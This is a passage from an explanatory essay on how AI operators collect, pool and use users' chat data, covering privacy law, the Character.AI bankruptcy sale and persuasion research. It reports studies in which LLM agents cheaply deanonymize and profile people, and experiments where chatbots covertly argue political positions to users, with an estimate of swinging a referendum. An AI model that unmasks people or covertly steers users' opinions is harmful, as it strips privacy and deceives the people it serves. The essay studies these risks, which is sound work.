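Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested AI agents on 338 people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links and asked the agents to identify each person using ordinary web searches. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These people had never tried to hide, as the researchers point out, so a careful person would be harder to find.

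They also tried the agents on interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Anthropic had released the transcripts with redactions meant to keep the scientists anonymous, but a redacted transcript can still reveal who someone is if it describes an unusual research project. The agents investigated 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and apparently identified nine of them, though nobody can fully verify the matches.

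In a separate test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set their method strictly enough that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

Everyone in that test had an account to find, which makes the method look better than it is. It made a wrong match for about one person in 200. If someone ran it at the same error rate on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 had an account, it would find about 45 correct accounts and about 46 wrong ones, so roughly half of its matches would be false.

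It is also cheap to start with a name and learn about the person's life. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that assembles a profile from public sources, given a name and an affiliation. It took less than 10 minutes and cost under $3 per person. Over 90% of the facts it reported were accurate, though this doesn't measure how many it missed. A stalker could easily afford $3, but profiling all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users this thoroughly would cost as much as $3.6 billion, which is too much to spend casually.

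### Simulating a particular person

A model that knows someone's age and city may still be unable to predict what they will think or do. A harder test of how much it knows about a person is whether it can answer new questions as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The same people also filled in surveys. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a person said and predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

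| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People were only 79.5% consistent with themselves, so that is a more sensible target for predictions than 100%. Demographics were almost useless, since predictions based on them were only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographics and people's own consistency. Much of this improvement took little data, since a random fifth of each interview was enough to reach 67.1% accuracy.

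The richer information didn't improve predictions of behaviour in five economic games, where participants chose how to divide or invest real money. The simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everybody, and their choices resembled textbook profit-seeking more than people's choices do.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Simulations given only demographics scored 0.746, simulations given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

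A guess near the middle of this scale is never very wrong, so accuracy can be high even if the twins barely distinguish one person from another. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's is more informative, because it shows how well the twins predict who will give higher answers than others. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people that each method accounts for, about 4% for the twins and 2% for demographics.

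Differences in the models and questions used could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked mostly about settled attitudes, which a long interview often reveals. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations the participants had never discussed. A system that has talked to someone for two years might therefore know that person's views on religion and marriage quite well but still be poor at predicting what they will do with $20. Neither team used chat histories, which run longer than any interview but don't come from a balanced set of questions. Much of their content may concern routine tasks, such as work on spreadsheets.

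### What other people reveal about you

The employee who asked for help with her complaint also gave OpenAI information about her manager, without asking him. Other people's data can also reveal something about you even if they never mention you. Economists call this a data externality.

Suppose an operator wants to predict how much two sisters, Anna and Beth, spend on medicine. People like them spend an average of $2,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the correlation between sisters is 0.8 (these figures are invented). Beth uploads her pharmacy receipts, which come to $3,000. Although Anna has told the operator nothing, the best guess for her spending is now $2,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $2,800. If spending follows a bell curve, the typical error of that guess falls from $1,000 to $1,000 × √(1 − 0.8²) = $600.

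Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, in *Too Much Data* (2022), measure lost privacy by how much the variance of the operator's estimate (the square of its typical error) falls. Beth's receipts remove 0.8², or 64%, of the variance for Anna. If Anna would want $10 to give up all her privacy, Beth's receipts have already taken away $6.40 worth, so Anna gains by selling her own for anything above $3.60. The same is true for Beth if she expects Anna to share. The operator can then buy both sets of receipts for $7.20, although the sisters lose privacy they value at $20. If knowing each sister's spending is worth $8 to the operator, it profits by $8.80, while the three of them together are $4 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that such markets can produce too much sharing at prices that are too low, even when everyone behaves sensibly.

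Strangers resemble one another much less than sisters do. If the correlation between two strangers is 0.1, one person's data removes only 1% of the variance for the other. But an operator with a billion users can look for the thousands of people most like Anna, and their combined data may reveal a good deal about her. This is one way more users could improve an operator's knowledge of each individual, apart from any effect on the model's skills.

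*The Economics of Social Data* (Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan, 2022) considers a company that buys data from many consumers and sells what it learns to firms. If the company collects the data without identities, each additional person adds very little to what it learns, so it has to pay that person very little. As the number of consumers grows, the company can keep nearly all of the information's value. Anonymous collection can therefore benefit consumers' privacy while being very profitable for the company.

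### One person and a billion

An operator may know a lot about its users as a group but little about any one of them. It can estimate the share of conversations that are about work to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000, whether it has ten million users or a billion. That sample is almost no help in predicting whether a particular user will write about work tomorrow.

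As with search queries, a huge user base adds little for common topics but matters for rare ones. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, an operator with ten million users has about 100 patients, too few to learn much about how treatments differ. An operator with a billion users has about 10,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published population-level results. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages. Health, fitness, beauty or self-care accounted for 5.7% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Because users send billions of messages a day, even 1.9% amounts to tens of millions daily.

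Anthropic's tool Clio groups similar conversations and describes each group. In its first analysis, in 2024, the company examined a million conversations with Claude and found that coding was the most common use. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. Anthropic also reported that conversations about elections made up less than 0.5% of use for most of 2024 and just over 1% shortly before the US presidential vote. A polling company would struggle to notice some of these patterns because it would rely on people telling interviewers what they had asked an AI.

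OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep their analysts from learning about individuals. OpenAI's software strips out names and other identifying details, and a model then sorts the messages into categories, so the researchers see totals and never the messages. When they compared use across occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details, discards groups with too few people, and uses a model to check the descriptions of the remaining groups before anyone reads them.

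These methods make the published figures fairly safe, and much safer than the redacted interviews from which Lermen and colleagues identified people. But they protect people only from the analysis, since the operator still has the logs. The methods also preserve general patterns, because the analysis would be useless without them. A finding that people who ask about one medicine often go on to ask about another contains nobody's name, but the operator could apply it to the next person who asks about the first medicine.

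## What allows or prevents the pooling of users' data

An operator's own terms, the law and the design of the service all limit how far it can combine the conversations it stores from a billion people, though the terms are the easiest of these to change.

### What the operators promise

OpenAI trains on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment in which it works, and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change that setting.

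For business accounts the default is the reverse, and the same goes for requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface.

The table compares five operators. The entries for OpenAI describe its terms in late 2026. The other entries describe rules that the companies set out in 2025, except for Anthropic's February 2026 promise to keep ads out of Claude. Claude, Gemini and Copilot still used chats by default in September 2026, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026).

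| | Trains on consumer chats by default | Keeps chats for | People may read them | Chats inform ads | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No training by default, no ads |
| Anthropic | Yes, with an opt-out | Up to 5 years if training is on, 30 days if off | Yes, mainly after feedback or suspected misuse | No ads | No training by default |
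| Google | Yes, with an opt-out | 18 months by default, up to 3 years if a reviewer has seen them | Yes | No | No training on Workspace data without permission |
| Meta | Yes, with a right to object in the EU | No fixed period | Yes | Yes, though not at first in the EU or UK | Can run Llama models on their own servers |
| Microsoft | Yes in most countries, with an opt-out | 18 months by default | Yes | Yes, if the user allows personalised ads | No training of the underlying models on Microsoft 365 Copilot data |

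Business contracts matter a great deal to Patel's argument because they prevent training on much of the work that would teach a model most. A company's AI agents see whether an invoice was right or a repair held, but by default OpenAI can't train on any of it. This protection depends on the account used. If an employee pastes a company document into a personal ChatGPT account, the consumer rules apply to it.

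Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of these five companies and Amazon in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats too. King and colleagues recommended that companies train only on the chats of people who had actively agreed, and that they filter out personal information first.

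The training defaults have hardly changed since then, but advertising has changed more. Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose ads and posts in December 2025, and OpenAI started testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system that picks an ad can use the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and memory. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics, or show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

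OpenAI's privacy policy now allows it to receive data from advertisers, such as what a user has bought from them (PPC Land, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*). OpenAI could therefore learn that someone who asked about running shoes in March bought a pair in April, even if that person never mentioned the purchase. PPC Land reports that the company's internal target for advertising revenue in 2026 is $2.4 billion, which gives it a reason to link purchases to conversations.

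Smaller companies are often vaguer about whether they train on user data. *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character* (Chen, 2026) reports that the security site Cybernews looked at 500 AI companies and found that 42% didn't mention training on user data in their privacy policies, while another 21% explained it poorly. A company that doesn't mention training may not train on chats, but it has made no promise that users can hold it to.

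### Law that limits use, and law that forces disclosure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to state its purposes for collecting personal data and forbids it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. For example, if an employee sends ChatGPT a complaint about her manager, OpenAI can process the complaint to write a reply. The company also needs a legal basis if it wants to train on the complaint or use it to choose ads.

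Consent is one legal basis for using personal data, but companies usually rely on "legitimate interests" for training. The operator must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's interests don't outweigh it. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that training an AI model can pass this test, depending on the case. Stricter rules cover data about health, religion and politics. These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because the operator can't predict when a user will mention an illness.

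Users can also object to a particular use of their data, ask for a copy of it and ask the company to erase it. Asking for a copy works fairly well, as the studies of donated ChatGPT records show. Erasure works on logs and memory, but poorly on what a model has already learned.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, to get a user's consent before combining personal data from a designated service, such as Google Search, with data from their other services. A company that owns a search engine, a video site and an assistant therefore can't merge a European user's records from all three unless the user agrees.

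These rules seem to have had some effect on products. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Begeek reports that Meta gives EU users ways to object that it doesn't offer everywhere. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Americans depend more on state laws and companies' promises.

A court can override those promises. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Until 26 September, OpenAI had to keep deleted and temporary conversations. The order didn't cover Enterprise customers, or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their requests.

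The publishers then asked to see some of the conversations. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. That is probably less than a day's worth of ChatGPT's traffic, and the lawyers must keep the conversations confidential. But removing names protects users' privacy less than it used to, as Anthropic's redacted interviews with scientists showed.

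Police can ask an AI company for a particular person's conversations, or for the identity of the person who wrote certain prompts. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on an American warrant of the second kind, served on OpenAI, which it believed was the first known. An undercover agent was investigating the administrator of a child abuse site, who had mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some of the exchanges. Those few sentences were enough for agents to ask OpenAI who the user was.

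Search warrants and preservation orders apply to any data an operator has stored, regardless of why it was stored, so an operator that keeps less data has less to hand over.

### The sale of Character.AI

Companies usually reserve the right to transfer user data if somebody buys them. This can matter a lot for an app like Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Some characters posed as therapists or doctors, and people told them about self-harm, eating disorders and thoughts of suicide.

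Character.AI had made statements about users' data that were hard to reconcile. It wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to disclose certain information in a sale of assets, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If a user asked the chatbot whether their conversation was private, it replied that it would share nothing without their permission. The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous".

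Under American bankruptcy law, a court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy. The ombudsman advises the judge but cannot veto the sale. Congress introduced this requirement after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried in 2000 to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. In Character.AI's case, the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that by 18 November, after pressure from the states, the court had ordered the appointment, and that the government chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

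In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. The form of contract that the company wrote and filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

The opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The company was registered in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The signed contract depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without their further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about privacy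 and age checks expired when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general from both parties objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The attorneys general complained that:

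- the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data;
- it could pass the data on to a new owner without telling users, the states or the court;
- Character.AI had told bidders things about its safety failures that it had not told the court;
- federal law forbids companies to share data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

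They asked the court to reject the terms and the lead bidder, and to refuse the $350,000 that Smirks and Pangs would collect if somebody else won. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction of Character.AI with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Under the sale terms, adults' accounts and chat histories move to Smirks and Pangs so that those users can keep using the app, but under-18s' accounts and associated data do not. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about $24.7 million of the bid was in cash and that the buyer belongs to a fund managed by the New York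 investment firm Octave Advisors. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

The attorneys general got minors' accounts excluded from the deal, but it still includes adults' chats about self-harm. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that assurance gives users much less protection than a condition in the court's order.

Character.AI insists that this is not a sale to a data buyer, and the claim has some merit. The buyer also got the brand, the apps and the AI models, and even if we attribute the whole $32 million to the roughly 19 million adult American accounts, each one cost about $1.70. An August auction was more clearly a sale of data. Google won the de-identified data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines with a bid of $10 million, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026).

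If Character.AI trained its models on children's conversations, the buyer gets whatever the models learned from them, in the weights, even if minors are excluded. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should have paused the sale of both data and models until it knew how the company had built the models.

OpenAI promises never to sell user data to advertisers, but its policy also allows it to transfer that data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. Although OpenAI is in no danger of ending up like Character.AI soon, its records could outlast its current owners and managers, so users who trust them with their data are also trusting their successors.

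### Systems that can't pool everything

Operators can also design a service so that they can't break certain promises, or can break them only with difficulty. This protects users against leaks of stored data as well as changes of policy. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported one such leak in September.

The simplest way to prevent pooling is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The operator then receives nothing, so it has no logs to sell or hand to a court. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, so many products send harder requests to a data centre, and those requests lose this protection. The conversation also stays on the phone, so a thief or a police officer who has the phone may be able to read it.

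Sealed computing is meant to offer the same privacy with a large model. Ordinary encryption protects a message only until it reaches the operator, who decrypts it. Apple announced a sealed system in 2024 for requests too hard for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks a cryptographic proof that the server is running software that outsiders can inspect. It then encrypts the request so that only that server can open it. The server answers and deletes the request, and the operator's staff can't read it. Users still have to trust the hardware and the people who inspect the software. They also lose the protection if an agent passes their data to an airline or a bank. A stricter method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but it has been far too slow for large language models.

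Both designs stop the operator from learning about its users, but they also stop the model from learning from them. Federated learning allows the model to learn from users without collecting their raw data. Google has used it for the keyboard on Android phones since 2017. Each phone trains a copy of the model on what its owner types, keeps the text, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes to improve the shared model, as in Hinton's account of identical copies that share what they learn.

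In federated learning, users' devices send changes to a model's weights instead of raw data, but researchers have reconstructed pictures and sentences from a single device's update. Operators can reduce this risk with a protocol that reveals only the sum of many updates, though the finished model may still have memorised someone's address. Phones also cannot train a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so federated learning suits keyboard prediction much better than ChatGPT.

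Differential privacy deals with what the final result reveals. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two datasets that are identical except that one person's data is in only one of them. A randomised procedure *M*, such as a count with some noise added, is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* = 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with your data as without it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that you were in the data could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. With *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. With *ε* = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee, so a company that advertises differential privacy without giving *ε* tells users little about how well their data is protected.

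In differential privacy, the amount of noise added to a count depends on *ε* and not on the number of users. To publish how many users asked about a rare disease with *ε* = 1, an operator can add random noise that changes the count by about one person on average. That is an error of 1% if the operator has 100 such users, and 0.01% if it has 10,000. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy less for a large operator than for a small one.

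Differential privacy has reduced performance much more when used to train language models. In 2025 Google trained a small model called VaultGemma with *ε* of at most 2, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Even then, the guarantee covered only single passages of text, and it would be much weaker for a person who had written thousands of them, because the *ε*s add up.

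Differential privacy is also designed to preserve general patterns, so an operator can still apply what it has learned from other people to you. It guarantees only that the operator would have learned the same patterns without your data.

### Orders to share

Competition authorities often want data to be shared rather than confined. If a company is dominant because it has the most data, they can make it share that data, and they have started to do so in search.

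In the US antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google must give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and some of its records of what users searched for and clicked. To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards and show that it plans to compete in general search. AI companies can qualify, and Mehta treated chatbots as the most likely source of real competition. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing during the appeal.

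The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar rule. Google must offer other search engines its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. The law was written with search engines in mind, so it was unclear whether a chatbot that searches the web counts as one. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to settle how Google must comply, including whether chatbot providers are eligible to receive the data.

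The privacy risk of pooling users' data is easy to underestimate, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname.

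In Europe, Google responded by releasing only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. Its rival DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99% of distinct queries. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, but Cliqz's experiment showed that they are also the ones a small search engine needs most. This makes it hard for a regulator to make the shared data both safer and more useful. In Allcott and colleagues' simulations, Google's data did little to help Bing win users, and sharing only the popular queries would probably change the market even less.

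Neither rule requires OpenAI to share anything. OpenAI can request Google's data while keeping ChatGPT's conversations to itself, apart from what users export when they leave. Extending such an order to chatbots would be much harder than it was for search. Requests to a chatbot seldom repeat, so a 30-user threshold would remove nearly all conversations, and a lower threshold would expose details of people's health, quarrels and debts to every qualifying company.

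## Whether knowing people makes it easier to persuade them

Detailed records of a billion people help an operator change what those people think only if knowing someone makes that person easier to persuade, even if the operator is free to use the records. Experiments can test this, but the results are easy to misread because a chatbot can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person, and someone who changes their mind may change it back within months.

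### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people skilled at persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work. Across four experiments, 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

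| Persuader | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted people's views by 13 or 14 points. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Coaching for 43 of them consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

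The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart. Typing probably puts canvassers at a disadvantage, since they usually work by talking.

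In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

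Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AI is persuasive in written conversation, and it won Hackenburg and colleagues' contests while talking to strangers.

### What personal facts add

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data helps with persuasion. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of greater agreement after the debate were 81.2% higher with a GPT-4 opponent that had these six facts than with a human opponent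 who didn't. GPT-4 with these facts gained an average of 0.36 points more on a five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

That comparison changes both the debater and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts isolates the effect of the information. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. If points rise in proportion to the logarithm of the odds, the six facts added about 6 points out of 100, with a range from just below zero to about 12.

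*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much smaller effect. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Others were trained on such data plus nine facts about each person, such as age and party, or had their replies chosen by software that had learned to pick the most persuasive one for that person. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points (range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

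Chance could account for most of the difference between the two studies. Each version of GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment debated only 150 people, and 0.43 lies well within their wide range.

The length of the replies may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments, and knowing the listener might have helped it choose them. A model that makes dozens of claims may hit on one that appeals to a particular person without knowing anything about them. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

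Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An operator whose guesses about users' age and gender were as poor as those Llama 3.3 made from ChatGPT logs might therefore do better with generic messages.

However, a test that uses only a handful of facts about each person is weak, because an operator could know much more. Park and colleagues' interviews predicted people's opinions much better than demographics did, and the profiles that ChatGPT's memory builds are probably closer to an interview than to demographics.

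*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) came closer to testing memory. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. On the last day, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that made some impossible suggestions. Those who had used the version with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group, but on average they accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones. The difference in plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis and could easily be a fluke.

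Over the five days, people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, whether or not it remembered them. Familiarity seemed to matter more than personal information. However, advice about a quarrel with a sister differs from an argument about tax, and the study did not measure political opinions.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Among people in the 2026 study who answered again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

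If persuasion fades, repeating the conversation should help, and an assistant that people use every day can do so far more easily than a canvasser can. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built their own chatbot, and participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. After everyone had used the chatbot for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups:

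- For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (range −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (range 16.9 to 24.9).

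The 21 points are a difference in the share of people who support the policy, so they aren't directly comparable to Hackenburg and colleagues' 13, which is an average movement on a scale. The open conversation moved people's views on basic income by 0.49 on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points out of 100 and almost the same as in the British experiments. The covert arguments moved them by about 1 point out of 100.

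The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's chatbot. Even then, 40% of its users never saw a mention. Among those who did, the effect was about twice as large as across all its users, but still only a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing mention in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert chatbot's mentions typically contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation.

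Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less inclined to keep using it. An operator whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

Covert instructions worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as much as the eight-week test on basic income had, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. The subtlety of the instructions therefore only partly explains why the basic income test had a smaller effect.

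### What one point could do to an election

Suppose 150 million people vote in a referendum, and one operator's assistant covertly argues for Yes to half of them. If 1% of those 75 million people switch from No to Yes, Yes gains 750,000 votes, or 0.5% of the total, and No loses the same number, so the gap between them changes by one percentage point. A No victory by 50.4% to 49.6% would become a Yes victory by 50.1% to 49.9%.

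This probably overstates the effect, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. An operator that wants Yes to win can't convert users who already support Yes. If half of its users do, it has only 37.5 million people to persuade and would gain 375,000 votes, enough to reverse the result only if No would otherwise have won with less than 50.25%.

Even the smaller figure depends on several assumptions:

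- The true effect is 1 point. The experiment's range would allow anything from a loss of 600,000 votes to a gain of nearly 1.4 million.
- Users see as much persuasion as in the experiment, where the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.
- Votes are as easy to change as opinions about basic income. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on divisive issues and in prominent elections. In American trials by Hause Lin and colleagues, even open conversations of about six minutes moved support for presidential candidates by only about four points out of 100, according to PsyPost.
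- The effect lasts until people vote.
- Nobody exposes the operator, and no rival assistant pushes the other way.

An operator could get the same result by having one open conversation with about one user in 21, if each worked as well as in the experiment. The difficulty is getting users to have that conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks. But a politically engaged minority probably has most of these conversations, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

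Personal records may be more useful for choosing whom to persuade than for choosing what to tell them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points on average, but it moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2 points. That difference is far larger than the 0.43 points gained by tailoring the argument, though people who already agree also have less room to move. A campaign with a limited budget would gain a lot from knowing who disagrees. An operator that can talk to everybody at little extra cost would gain fewer votes from knowing this, but it could leave its supporters alone so that fewer people have a chance to notice the persuasion.

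### Years of trust

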